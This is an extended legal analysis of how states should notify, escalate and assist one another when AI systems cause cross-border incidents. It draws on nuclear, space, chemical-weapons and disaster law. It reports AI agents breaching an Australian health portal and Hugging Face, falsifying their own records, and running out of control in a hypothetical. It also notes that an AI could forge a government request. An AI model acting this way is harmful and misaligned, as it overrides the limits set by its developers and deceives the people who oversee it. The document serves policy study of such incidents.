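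KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) dates the intrusion to 18 July, but the released documents point to June. OpenAI therefore took 83 days to tell Australia and had known about the breach for at least 29 of them. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI said it had spent this time "validating and investigating the facts".

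The United States was the home state, and it was also the host state if the agent ran on American computers. Nobody seems to have known about the breach until August, so nobody could have warned Australia before then. OpenAI knew from August to 10 September, but none of these accounts suggests that the American government did. Australia could argue that it should have known, because OpenAI had admitted on 21 July that its agents were behind the attack on Hugging Face, and the government could then have asked whether they had broken in anywhere else.

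Even so, the claim would probably fail because the harm was too slight. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the information "not particularly sensitive", and the government has since published it. The American government probably owed Australia a warning only as a matter of courtesy.

If the agent had corrupted hospital records, however, the United States would have had to warn Australia as soon as it knew and make OpenAI stop any agents that were still dangerous. Even then, it is unclear whether the duty to warn would have begun on 12 August, because no federal law specifically required OpenAI to tell the government. The same 29 days could have passed without the United States knowingly withholding anything.

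Australia owed other states very little, since the harm did not start on its territory. Its main duty was to protect its own people, but the warning moved slowly through its government. The email sat in the mailbox for almost 36 hours. The agency rated the incident as low impact, and the prime minister's office did not hear of it for nine days. According to Information Age, a senior security official at the agency also hoped OpenAI would agree not to publish anything without mutual consent. That is understandable, but if other governments run the same software, such secrecy could delay a warning they need.

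Under changes Albanese announced on 10 November, companies will have to report immediately when their models "go rogue", according to CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website*. The recommendation itself is only that the government should "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). For now, companies decide for themselves whether to disclose such breaches, although OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament that they would welcome a reporting law, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*. The government plans to introduce legislation in 2027. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that companies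 that report in time should receive some protection from penalties, which would give them less reason to stay quiet.

Such a law lets an affected state obtain a warning directly from the foreign company, without waiting for the company's home state to find out. It is easiest to enforce against a company that does business in the affected state, since a developer with no office or customers there could ignore the law at little risk.

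### What a notification treaty could copy from nuclear law

After the explosion at Chernobyl in April 1986, the Soviet Union said nothing publicly for about two days, by which time a Swedish power station had detected the radiation. Five months later, states adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which replaces the vague duty to warn with a procedure. If an accident has released radioactive material or is likely to, and the release may cross a border and matter for safety in another country, the state must notify the countries at risk "forthwith", directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency. The duty also covers accidents at private plants.

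The convention also lists what the state must report, including the time, place, assumed cause and likely development of the accident. The state must send what it has and update it later, without waiting to finish its investigation. Each party names a contact point that is available at all hours. Under similar rules, OpenAI's need to validate the facts would not have justified waiting a month to tell Australia, and the message would have gone to a staffed office. In an AI version, the report could include the identity of the model, the location of known copies, the addresses and keys they use, and which countermeasures have worked.

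An AI treaty might repeat two weaknesses of the convention. The state where an accident happens decides for itself whether the release could matter to other states, and it need not report accidents with nuclear weapons. An AI incident may also be harder to trace than a radiation release. Sweden could measure the radiation and use the wind to work out where it came from. A victim of an AI agent may see only a rented server in a third country, just as Hugging Face saw an intrusion without knowing whose model was responsible. A state can hide an AI incident more easily than a reactor fire, or fail to hear of it at all, so a treaty would do little unless its parties first required their developers to report incidents to them.

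### Deciding which incidents deserve a warning

Somebody must also decide which incidents are serious enough to need an international response. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) develops eight criteria for deciding this and tests them on ten real incidents and variations of them. Each incident receives one of three results: "escalate" if it needs international coordination, "alert" if sharing information or offering support is enough, and "discard" if no international response is necessary. The Medicare breach was not among the ten, but the criteria are easy to apply to it.

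| Criterion | Likely answer for the Medicare breach |
|---|---|
| 1. Did AI help cause the incident? | Yes |
| 2. Is this type of incident excluded, for example as military? | No |
| 3. Did the AI assist with weapons of mass destruction, did the weights leak, or did the developer lose control? | Probably not, since OpenAI could still stop its agents |
| 4. Does it share a root cause with other recent incidents? | Probably, with the attack on Hugging Face |
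| 5. Has severe or catastrophic harm occurred? | No |
| 6. Does containment need international coordination? | No, Australia could close the portal itself |
| 7. Has irreversible damage in one country affected others? | No |
| 8. Was it a near miss that revealed a danger to other systems? | Yes, the next portal might hold patient records |

The breach would therefore deserve an alert. State C's emergency would meet the third criterion and go straight to "escalate", even before anyone had confirmed harm in the hospitals. Gomez and colleagues borrowed the idea of direct escalation from the World Health Organization's rules, under which a single case of smallpox requires notification. They would allow it where there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and no single party can see both the danger and its effects. The hypothetical meets all three conditions, the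 last because the developer sees the model and C sees the damage.

In the test, the criteria led to escalation for five incidents, an alert for two and no action for three. The one loss-of-control case, which involved a misaligned autonomous agent, led only to an alert. In one of the three discarded incidents, people had failed to pass on a credible warning. This is worrying because the scheme is meant to get warnings through. The same team built the criteria, chose the incidents and graded them, so the test is better at exposing faults than at proving that the criteria work.

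California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, requires a leak of model weights to be reported only if it has caused death, injury or property damage, by which time someone may have copied the weights many times. Its other thresholds are more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The European Union's AI Act also mostly requires reports only after harm, and some of its triggers, such as an infringement of fundamental rights, are hard to detect from a developer's data. Gomez and colleagues prefer thresholds like those the EU uses for computer failures in finance, which include disruption lasting over 24 hours or affecting at least two member states. They also want authorities to assess related incidents together, which would have been useful in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into several organisations and each victim saw only its own case.

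### The channel between the United States and China

The United States and China, the two countries with the most advanced AI, have been discussing their own warning system for some time. American officials went to Switzerland in 2024 hoping for an emergency channel, but the Chinese delegation dismissed runaway AI as an almost theoretical concern and turned to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Interest revived in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic introduced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. Rivals have a particular reason to want such a channel, because each side could easily mistake a cyber incident caused by AI for deliberate escalation, as Tsinghua CISS, a security-studies centre in Beijing, warns.

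In September the United States proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that threaten national security (Report). The two presidents then made a fairly informal commitment to a channel. The summit ended without a formal agreement on AI (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*).

The threshold for a warning remained undecided. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo suggests that a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. A breach like the one in Australia would meet Triolo's threshold but not Chan's. Setting the threshold again means balancing the risk of too many false alarms against the risk of warning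 too late.

The details were due in November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that, before the talks, Bessent said the two sides would also share testing methods. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

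The presidents met in Shenzhen two days later. Xi called for more communication and coordination on AI safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent described the understanding on human involvement in military decisions as one of the trip's main achievements. That report does not mention the incident channel. As of early December, there appears to be no public confirmation that the channel is operating or that the two governments have agreed on a threshold. Even a working channel would have connected only China and the United States, so Australia would still have depended on OpenAI's email.

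## Whether one state must help another

General international law does not oblige State D to send experts to State B merely because D has them. The duty of due diligence does not require it either, because the danger does not come from D. The International Law Commission's 2016 articles on disasters also leave outside states largely free to decide whether to help. A duty for D would therefore have to come from a treaty. No treaty in force appears to cover loss of control, so governments would need a reason to accept a new one.

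### The argument from rescue

The simplest argument for such a duty has four premises:

1. People are in grave danger.
2. The state with authority over the place where the work must be done has asked for help.
3. Another state is able to help.
4. That state can do so at an acceptable cost.

On this argument, the other state must help if all four are true. Most people accept a similar duty between individuals. In 1972 the philosopher Peter Singer argued that anyone who passes a child drowning in a shallow pond ought to wade in, even if it ruins their clothes. The law does not always enforce this moral duty. France and Germany punish people who fail to help in an emergency, but English law generally does not. Governments also differ from passers-by because they spend other people's money and have special duties to their own population.

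States have indirectly accepted a duty of this kind at sea. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, each state must require the captains of ships flying its flag to help people in danger of being lost, unless this would seriously endanger the ship, its crew or its passengers. In *An e-SOS for Cyberspace*, Hollis (2011) proposed a similar duty for cyberspace. Victims of the most severe cyberattacks could send out a distress call, and those with a duty to respond would have to offer whatever help they reasonably could. Hollis focused on helping victims because attackers are usually anonymous, which makes them hard to control through law, and because political and economic barriers had blocked regulation of the technology or the victims.

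The proposal suits loss of control fairly well because the duty does not depend on who or what caused the danger. *An SOS for Cyberspace?* (Opinio Juris, 2010), an early outline of the idea, lists hurricanes, pirates and equipment failure as dangers the SOS already covers. B would not have to prove that it had been attacked, or even that the system was misaligned.

Eric Jensen, another law professor, raised several difficulties in *A Response to Duncan Hollis, An e-SOS for Cyberspace* (2011). Hollis's answers in *Duncan B. Hollis Responds to Professors Eric Jensen and Jonathan Zittrain* (2011) are a useful test of the four premises.

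**Grave danger.** Jensen thought that the SOS works only because people rarely use it, whereas cyberattacks happen all the time. Hollis answered that distress calls are common too. The US Coast Guard received 31,562 in 2003 and saved an estimated 5,104 lives. This answer is only partial, because a coast guard is a standing service that a country pays for, and the figures do not show that foreigners would respond so often. In any case, Hollis would limit the duty to severe attacks, judged by their timing, scale and indirect effects. States could define severity by the effects, such as deaths, or by the target, such as hospitals. Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard feared that governments would call too many attacks severe if they judged severity by the target.

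State C's hospitals would pass either test. To be useful early, the duty would also have to cover a system that has escaped but not yet hurt anyone.

In this scheme victims decide for themselves whether to ask for help, and Hollis expects some not to ask because they do not want strangers inside their systems. Others will ask even though they are very capable. Google, for example, negotiated terms for help from the US National Security Agency after the hacking campaign known as Aurora.

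In the hypothetical, C can ask D to help restore C's hospitals, but it cannot invite D into a data centre in B. If B does not ask for help, D has no duty to work there, however many patients are in danger. The argument needs B's request because the request also gives D the consent that makes its help lawful, even though requiring one looks like a flaw when a drowning child does not have to ask for rescue.

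**The ability to help.** Only ships near enough to arrive in time can do much for a ship in distress, but a call for help over the internet could reach everyone. If everyone has the same duty to respond, each may wait for someone else to act. Hollis suggests choosing helpers partly by their "technical proximity" to the victim. The operator of a network carrying an attack would have to block it, and so would a state to which the victim had traced the traffic, even if the attack had begun elsewhere. Under this rule, Russia would have had to block attack traffic that crossed its networks on the way to Estonia in 2007, whether or not it was responsible for the attack. These first responders could call in others if they could not cope.

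In the hypothetical, the operator in B and the developer in A would respond first. D would have to act only if they needed something D could supply. It may be hard to tell whether D can supply it, since many of the best experts work for private companies and D's government may employ very few.

**Grounds for refusal.** A ship's captain may refuse to attempt a rescue because of serious danger, but not because it would waste fuel. By that standard, D could not refuse merely because its engineers' time is expensive. Having to reveal secret methods is a more serious burden, and Jensen expected it to discourage the most sophisticated helpers. Hollis agreed that this was a problem, and would let helpers say in advance what they can provide and on what conditions. D might also become a target, or need its experts at home because the same model is running there. If D alone judges whether these burdens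 justify refusal, its duty amounts to little more than considering the request.

The argument is persuasive as a moral one, at least for cheap remote help such as analysing logs. But governments' existing commitments suggest that they would be cautious about accepting it as law.

### What states have already promised

Temple Law School, where Hollis teaches, says that UN experts included a version of his duty among the norms for cyberspace they agreed on in 2015. The school has an interest in saying so, but the resemblance is clear. Under the norm, "States should respond to appropriate requests for assistance by another State" when malicious acts are affecting that state's critical infrastructure. *International Cooperation to Mitigate Cyber Operations Against Critical Infrastructure* (Kastelic, 2021) is entirely about this norm.

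The norm is weak because a state can "respond" by saying no. In their 2021 guidance, the United Nations experts went further and wrote that states should offer any help they have the capacity to give, if it is reasonably available and practicable. States do not have to guarantee a result, and they may bring in private companies. The experts also recommended standard forms for requests and replies, so that D could quickly tell B what it would send, when and on what terms. But the United Nations' *Final report of the open-ended working group* (2025) confirms that the norm is still voluntary.

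D could also argue that the norm does not apply because a system that nobody directed to attack anyone is not "malicious". The norm is more useful to C than to B. C can ask D for help with its hospitals, and can ask B to stop the activity coming from B's territory. B can ask D for help under the norm only if B's own critical infrastructure is under attack.

Space law obliges states to consider a request for help but allows them to refuse it. Article XXI of the *Convention on International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects* (1972) applies when such damage endangers many lives or seriously disrupts living conditions or vital services. If the injured state asks for help, the parties, and in particular the state that launched the object, "shall examine the possibility of rendering appropriate and rapid assistance". The 1986 nuclear assistance convention similarly obliges a state only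 to decide promptly whether it can help and to reply. B might well get more help from a government that took the voluntary cyber norm seriously than from one that did the minimum under Article XXI.

The Biological Weapons Convention commits its parties to help one another, but with a political condition. Under Article VII, quoted in full in *Assistance, Response and Preparedness under the Biological Weapons Convention* by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), each party "undertakes to provide or support assistance" to a party that asks. The duty begins only if the Security Council decides that a breach of the convention has put the requesting state in danger, and any of the five permanent members can veto that decision. A similar condition on AI assistance would be a serious defect, because the leading developers are based in the United States and China, which are both permanent members.

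According to UNODA, no state has invoked Article VII since the convention entered into force in 1975. The article is a single sentence, and UNODA notes that it gives no guidance on how to make a request, what evidence to attach or how other parties should respond. A treaty on AI would have to settle these points before a state needs help.

Article X of the Chemical Weapons Convention gives a party the right to request and receive help if it considers that someone has used chemical weapons against it. The article also covers certain threats. Its terms are set out in *Assistance and Protection Against Chemical Weapons*, from the OPCW, the organisation that implements the convention. Every party "undertakes to provide assistance through the Organization", but it may choose how. It can pay into a fund, agree with the OPCW to supply help on demand, or declare what kind of help it might give. If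 it later cannot provide what it declared, it must still assist in some other way. A rich state can therefore comply by paying into the fund, without sending anybody, as the OPCW's *Ensuring Preparedness* confirms.

Article X also sets deadlines. The OPCW's director-general forwards a request at once to the states that have volunteered emergency help, opens an investigation within 24 hours and normally has 72 hours to complete it. The executive council then has 24 hours to meet and another 24 to decide on further help. It decides by simple majority, so no state has a veto. The procedure can take five or six days, longer than the break-in at Hugging Face, which took about three. But if there is sufficient proof of victims and immediate action is indispensable, the director-general must start helping without waiting for the council. An AI treaty would need this emergency route more than the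 ordinary one.

The strongest wording is in the 1968 Rescue Agreement, annexed to the UN General Assembly's *Agreement on the Rescue of Astronauts, the Return of Astronauts* (1967). Under Article 5(4), a state that has reason to believe that a space object on its territory is hazardous may notify the "launching authority", normally the state responsible for the launch. The launching authority "shall immediately take effective steps" to eliminate the danger, under the direction and control of the notifying state.

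| Commitment | Legal force | What the same wording would require for an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| UN cyber norm on assistance | Voluntary | D should answer the request and offer what is practicable |
| Space Liability Convention, Article XXI | Binding | D, and especially A, must consider helping |
| Biological Weapons Convention, Article VII | Binding | D must provide or support help if the Security Council finds that a breach has endangered the requesting state |
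| Chemical Weapons Convention, Article X | Binding | D must contribute in one of the permitted ways |
| Rescue Agreement, Article 5(4) | Binding | A must remove the danger under B's direction |

Only the state from which the danger came has an unconditional duty to act. States have been much more reluctant to promise specific help with dangers that others created. The Rescue Agreement contains a partial exception. When astronauts come down on the high seas, parties in a position to help must do so if necessary. But that duty concerns a few people in a place that belongs to no state, and it would rarely cost much.

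### Whether the developer's home state owes more

The reasoning behind Article 5(4) seems to apply to A. The launching state launched a dangerous object and knows best how it works, while the state where it lands had no say in the launch. Similarly, A's developer built the model and knows its safeguards, and the patients in C never agreed to the risk. The duty does not depend on fault, so A and B would not have to argue during the emergency about whose mistake it was. Because B directs the work, A's engineers could come to help without taking control of it.

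B's position is a little different from that of a country hit by a satellite, however, because its data centre accepted the customer who ran the model and presumably earned money by doing so. B therefore has some responsibility of its own, even if A has the better experts.

The comparison is even weaker when a model has many copies. A satellite may break into pieces, but nobody can duplicate it after launch. Copies of a model may be running in five countries, and may have been made by a customer, a thief or the model itself. If all five governments notified A on the same day, A would owe each of them immediate help. It might not have enough engineers, and Article 5(4) has no rule on whom to help first.

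If a developer in A publishes a model's weights and someone in another country modifies the model and runs it in B, it is unclear which state "launched" it. A is more like a country where someone published plans for a rocket that others then built and fired. A also has less special knowledge to offer, although the developer may have unpublished records of how it trained the model.

Finally, most advanced models come from private companies. Private companies launch satellites too, but the 1967 Outer Space Treaty makes states responsible for private activities in space and requires states to authorise and continually supervise them. *Outer Space Liability for Damages* confirms that most national space laws provide for this authorisation and supervision. More than one state may be responsible for the same private activity. We can reasonably expect a government to deal with a satellite whose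 launch it approved, but few governments approve each AI model before a company trains or releases it. A may know very little about the model in B, and may need a new law before it can order the developer's engineers to help.

The Rescue Agreement covers only space objects, so it cannot bind A here, but it would support a limited duty to help in a new treaty based on it. Due diligence probably already requires A to make the developer cancel its access keys and explain the AI model. The treaty would also require A to provide engineers to work under B's direction, and would prevent disputes about how much A knew before B's notice arrived. For an open-weight model, A would owe mainly the explanation and any records the developer had.

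Such a treaty should also specify who pays. The Rescue Agreement requires the launching authority to pay for recovering and returning objects, but its clause on costs does not mention removing hazards. This omission matters for objects like Cosmos 954, the nuclear-powered Soviet satellite that broke up over Canada in 1978.

### The call for a global contingency plan

Leading scientists from China and the West called for broader preparations after meeting in Venice in September 2024 as part of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Their *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) urges states to cooperate on emergency preparedness, a framework for assuring the safety of advanced models, and independent research into verification. The scientists thought that catastrophic risks could arrive at any time and that states should prepare regardless of how soon advanced systems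 appear.

Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* reprints the recommendations. States would agree on technical and institutional measures, and an international body would bring their AI safety authorities together. This body would make sure that each state adopted a minimum set of measures, including a register of models, disclosure by developers and tripwires (warning signs agreed in advance that prompt action). Experts and authorities would also draw up contingency plans and arrange incident reporting. *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), a summary by FAR.AI, describes these as commitments national authorities would make to one another.

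None of these proposals would oblige D to send help to B. Futurism quoted the aim of "a global contingency plan" and found the statement relatively vague about the risks and how they might arise. A plan can hardly set out who must respond to an emergency it does not specify. Still, B could use a register of models to find out which developer to call, and contingency plans could record which states have suitable experts. B would then have reason to think that the help it was requesting existed. However, the scientists spoke only for themselves, and their statement does not bind any government.

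### Objections to a duty

A government may object that no one else should decide how it uses its experts, money and secrets. This is a good argument against a duty that others try to impose, but not against a treaty, because a state exercises its sovereignty when it chooses to sign one. Letting each party choose its contribution beforehand, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does, should make signing easier. D would also need the right to keep its experts at home while it was dealing with copies of the same model. A government cannot simply promise the services of private specialists, but it could pass a law requiring companies to help, as the law of the sea requires states to make ships' captains help, or sign contracts in advance with specialists who are willing to go.

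Free riding is a more practical worry. If D has to rescue whoever asks, other governments may save money by not training their own experts. A treaty could require each party to make basic preparations, such as staffing an emergency contact point day and night and testing a way to isolate a data centre. According to Noema, the Venice scientists suggested making market access conditional on meeting global safety standards, and governments could use the same penalty to enforce these preparations. Refusing help in an emergency would be wrong, because the patients in C would suffer for B's neglect. Poor countries would also need training and money before anyone could fairly call them free riders.

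Developers might also become careless if they expected foreign governments to fix their failures, a problem insurers call moral hazard. The risk seems smaller than with a bank bailout, because a bailout saves the bank, but a recovery team would delete the running copies and might give evidence to regulators. A successful rescue would reduce the damage, and so the compensation the developer might owe, but that is no reason to leave patients in danger. More importantly, accepting help should not cancel anyone's liability. Article XXI of the Space Liability Convention expressly leaves the parties' other rights and obligations unchanged, so a launching state that helps must still pay for the damage. An AI treaty could include the same rule and require the developer to repay D's expenses. A may also regulate its developers lightly if most of the harm falls abroad, which is another reason to give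 A a heavier duty than D.

The hardest objection to answer is that help may strengthen a rival. If D is the United States and B is China, or the reverse, D's team might have to reveal tools that B could later use in an attack, and B might suspect the team of spying. Hollis would allow conditions that stop each side from exploiting the other's systems, but engineers cannot easily forget what they have seen.

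A list of the addresses the copies use, or advice on which accounts to delete, would make B safer without making it much more powerful. But spare computing power or advanced methods for controlling models could help B build better systems of its own. A treaty might therefore require help with containment and removal but leave help with recovery voluntary. Most governments would still insist on an exception for national security and would want to decide for themselves when it applied. The treaty could at least require D to explain a refusal and offer something less sensitive instead. Rivals would probably agree to more only if they thought a system loose in one country would soon threaten the other, and in that situation D would have its own reasons to help.

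## Asking for, accepting and refusing help

State D's officials may not start helping in State B's data centre until B agrees. The law is fairly clear on what counts as agreement. Whether B may refuse help is a newer question, and the fullest answer so far comes from rules drafted for disasters such as floods and earthquakes.

### What counts as consent

Article 20 of the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* contains the basic rule. If B validly consents to an act by D, the act does not wrong B as long as D stays within the limits of the consent. The articles date from 2001 and are not a treaty, but courts and governments generally accept this rule as customary law.

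Consent has to come from someone with the authority to give it. B's president, prime minister or foreign minister can normally consent, but other officials' authority depends on the subject. For example, the minister in charge of cyber security could probably invite a foreign team to examine servers, but the mayor of the town where the data centre stands could not.

Occasionally a junior official's conduct is enough to establish a state's consent. In 1910 Vinayak Savarkar, an Indian prisoner, escaped from a British ship at Marseille, and a French gendarme helped the British catch him and take him back on board. France demanded his return, but an arbitration tribunal ruled against it, and the Commission later explained the result as implied consent. D would be unwise to rely on this case, because helping to catch an escaped prisoner is a much smaller matter than letting a foreign agency into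 a country's computers.

B's consent is also invalid if D obtained it by threatening force, bribing an official or deceiving B. For example, if D promised to delete the copies but secretly planned to keep the model weights, B could later argue that its consent was never valid. D also may not presume consent on the ground that B would have agreed if anyone had reached its ministers in time.

Some of the agents in the Hugging Face incident worked on ways to falsify their own records, and a more capable system might forge a request from B's government, a problem the Commission did not have to consider. D should therefore confirm any request through a contact it already knows, preferably by a route that does not depend on the compromised network.

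B can consent before or during the emergency. Consent given in advance is more likely to let D act in time. For example, B and D could agree now that D's team may connect to certain systems as soon as a named official in B asks. If B approves only afterwards, it is giving up a claim against D for something that was unlawful at the time.

Article 20 protects D only against complaints by the state that consented. If copies are running in five countries, D needs the consent of all five before it works on them. If D's work in B accidentally shuts down a service in State C, D cannot use B's consent as a defence against C's complaint.

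### Why the owner of the data centre cannot consent for the state

The company that owns the data centre controls the doors and the passwords, so D will usually need its cooperation. The company's permission may also mean that D's engineers are not trespassing or breaking B's computer misuse law. But the company cannot waive B's sovereignty, just as a hotel owner cannot authorise foreign police to arrest a guest.

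Under Article 32(b) of the Budapest Convention on cybercrime, one party may access computer data stored in another party's territory if a person with lawful authority to disclose the data voluntarily consents. States probably would not have needed this rule if private permission had always been enough, though some lawyers think it only confirmed existing practice. The rule covers only access to data, but a recovery team would also have to delete files and shut down machines.

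A private helper is in a different position. METR and Redwood needed only OpenAI's permission to investigate at its offices. If the data centre hires a security firm from D, the firm's engineers must obey B's laws and may need visas, but they do not exercise the authority of D's government. But if D's government directs their work, international law may treat their conduct as D's own. B should therefore ask a foreign contractor whose instructions it is following.

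B's consent does not by itself give D's team access to the owner's premises either. If the owner objects, B has to compel it under B's own law to let the team in. A government without that power could invite D's team and then be unable to get it access.

### Limits and withdrawal

The Commission uses aircraft to illustrate the limits of consent. A state that lets another's commercial planes cross its airspace has not agreed to flights carrying troops. Similarly, if B lets D search the machines rented by one customer, D may not search another customer's machines, even if the evidence points there. D has to ask again, which may cause delays, especially at night. A request would avoid some of these delays by stating which systems the team may enter, what it may change on them and for how long.

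B can also withdraw its consent. The Democratic Republic of the Congo once allowed Ugandan troops to act against rebels near their shared border. In a 2005 judgment in the dispute between the two countries, the International Court of Justice held that this consent was limited in place and purpose, and that Congo could withdraw it without any particular formality. Congo had done so by 8 August 1998 at the latest, when it accused Uganda of invasion at a summit.

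By that reasoning, an unambiguous message from B's government would end D's permission. What D's team had already done would remain lawful, but the team would have to stop work unless the agreement between B and D provided otherwise, even if its engineers thought stopping was a terrible mistake. An abrupt stop could be dangerous if they were halfway through a search for dormant copies or had temporarily switched off a safeguard. B and D could reduce the danger by agreeing beforehand on a handover that gives D's engineers a few hours to leave the machines isolated and explain their work to B's staff.

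### When a state must ask for help, and when it may refuse

Article 20 covers what D may do once B agrees, but not whether B should agree. The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on the protection of persons in the event of disasters* (2016) address that question. They are not binding in themselves, and it is unclear how much of them already reflects customary law, but governments are now using them as the basis for a treaty.

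The articles give the main role to the "affected State", the state where the disaster takes place. It must protect the people on its territory, and it directs and supervises the relief work. Article 11 also requires it to seek help to the extent that a disaster "manifestly exceeds its national response capacity". It may choose whom to ask, including other states, the United Nations and aid organisations. The word "manifestly" lets a government try its own experts first, but a government whose experts have plainly failed has a weaker case for not seeking help, even if it does not want to admit the failure.

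Under Article 13, as the International Law Commission adopted it, outside help requires the affected state's consent. That consent "shall not be withheld arbitrarily", and the state must answer an offer in good time whenever possible. Under Article 14, which Mexico reprints in its submission to the treaty negotiations, the state may attach conditions to the help, but these must take into account what the victims need. A condition that made the help useless would probably fail this test.

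The commentary gives three examples of when a refusal is not arbitrary: the state is able and willing to respond adequately with its own resources, it has already accepted enough suitable help from elsewhere, or the offer does not comply with the articles, for instance because the helper wants to favour one ethnic group. But if the offer does comply and no other help is available, there is a strong inference, according to the commentary, that a refusal is arbitrary.

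Even then, the articles give nobody a right to enter. Other governments can protest and, if the rule binds the state that refused, may be able to hold it responsible for a breach. But Article 13(1) still requires consent, so anyone acting without it needs a justification from elsewhere in international law. The ban on arbitrary refusal is therefore rather weak in an emergency, though a government that knows it will have to defend its decision may be slower to refuse.

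### Whether a runaway AI system is a disaster

These duties apply only in a disaster. Article 3 defines one as a calamitous event, or series of events, that results in widespread loss of life, great human suffering and distress, mass displacement, or large-scale damage to property or the environment. The event must also seriously disrupt the functioning of society. The cause does not matter, and the preamble mentions human-made disasters, so a disaster caused by a runaway AI system could qualify.

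The timing is a bigger problem, because the definition requires harm that has already happened.

| Situation in the hypothetical | Is it a disaster? | Who must seek help if overwhelmed, and not refuse it arbitrarily? |
|---|---|---|
| Copies are running out of control in B, but nobody is hurt | No | Nobody |
| Monitors fail in one hospital in C | Probably not, because society still functions | Nobody |
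| Hospitals fail across C and many patients die | Yes | C |
| B cuts power to the data centre, and its own emergency services collapse | Yes, if the suffering is great enough | B, and C if its hospitals have failed too |

In the first situation, outside experts could still help a great deal, but B may refuse their help for any reason or none. Article 9 requires states to reduce the risk of disasters, for example through risk assessments and early warning systems. This requirement would support a duty to prepare for such an incident, but not a duty to let D's engineers in.

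The third situation exposes a different gap. The articles assume that the people in danger and the place where rescuers must work are in the same country, as they usually are after an earthquake but often are not when the cause is software. People are dying in C, so C is the affected state and must not arbitrarily refuse help for its hospitals. But the help that would end the disaster has to be given in B, which may not be an affected state at all. Calling B one would mean treating the disaster as a series of events that began there, which stretches the ordinary meaning of the words.

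The duty of due diligence partly closes this gap. B must take reasonable measures to stop serious harm to C, and could defend itself by saying that it lacked the necessary experts. That defence is much weaker if D offered suitable experts and B refused them. The refusal would be evidence that B had failed in its duty to C, whether or not the articles on disasters applied to B.

Negotiators could also change the definition. The Tampere Convention of 1998, which makes it easier to bring telecommunications equipment into disaster areas, defines a disaster to include serious disruption that poses "a significant, widespread threat" to life, health, property or the environment. With similar wording in the new treaty, B could be in a disaster before anyone had died, if the copies were disrupting its society and threatening lives. The definition would have to be broader to cover a system that had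 escaped but not yet disrupted anything, and even broader to cover a state that hosts the danger while others suffer the effects.

### The treaty negotiations in late 2026

In December 2024 the UN General Assembly decided that states should conclude a binding treaty based on the Commission's articles by the end of 2027. According to the United Nations, the main conference will run from 25 January to 12 February 2027, with two more weeks in August if necessary. The conference was planned for Manila, but the United Nations later announced that it would not take place there. In early September the United Nations was still considering a new location.

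Treaty negotiators did not yet have an agreed text in late 2026, because governments had done more to collect proposals than to choose between them. A working group discussed the articles in April 2026. Its chair's report, in UN Transcripts' *Sexta Comisión, 41ª sesión plenaria, Asamblea General, 80° período de sesiones* (2026), recommended that officials combine the Commission's draft and all the proposed amendments in a single document. Any government that missed the May deadline can still take its amendments directly to the conference.

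The preparatory committee met in New York from 31 August to 4 September to forward this document to the conference and discuss its procedure. Syria joined the talks for the first time (Alzuhairi, *Syria joins UN talks on landmark disaster protection convention*, 2026). That week, the Red Cross and a group of astronauts campaigned for the treaty at the UN. They pointed out that international treaties protect astronauts in distress, but no comprehensive global treaty helps countries reduce bureaucracy and coordinate aid after a flood (Crónica, *Cruz Roja y astronautas exigen pacto global para personas ante catástrofes naturales*, 2026). They hope the treaty would speed up customs checks and the arrival of relief teams, which would be just as useful to a team bringing replacement servers.

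The requirement of consent seems likely to stay in the disaster treaty. In the October 2025 debate, summarised in the United Nations' *Sixth Committee (Legal)* record, governments insisted on consent, although one view was that the treaty should allow help without it. Brazil's *Protection of Persons in the Event of Disasters* (2025) would add to the preamble that disaster aid may never justify intervention in a state's domestic affairs. In 2024, the United Nations recorded a preference for giving the affected state an even greater role.

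The ban on arbitrary refusal is probably more vulnerable. Some governments think the articles strike the right balance between the affected state and those who want to help. Others want changes, and some are wary of creating any new legal duties. China's *Proposed amendments to the draft articles on the protection of persons* call the decision to negotiate a positive step, but support for a treaty does not imply support for every article in it. If the conference works by consensus, a few determined governments could weaken the ban considerably.

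The definition of a disaster is also undecided. Several governments want a broad one that includes disasters made by humans, which would help in the case of AI. But Devpolicy Blog's *Pacific needs disaster displacement included in treaty* (2026) warns that some proposals would narrow it by removing the reference to mass displacement. If negotiators are hesitating over displacement, which disasters often cause, they may be unlikely to add the threat of a runaway AI system.

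### What governments fear when they refuse

On 12 August 2000, explosions sank the Russian nuclear submarine Kursk in the Barents Sea with 118 men on board. At least 23 survived the explosions and gathered in a compartment at the stern. Britain and Norway offered help within a few days, but the Russian navy said its own rescuers could manage. Those rescuers repeatedly failed to dock with the submarine. Russia accepted the offers on 16 August, and on 21 August Norwegian divers opened the escape hatch and found the compartment flooded.

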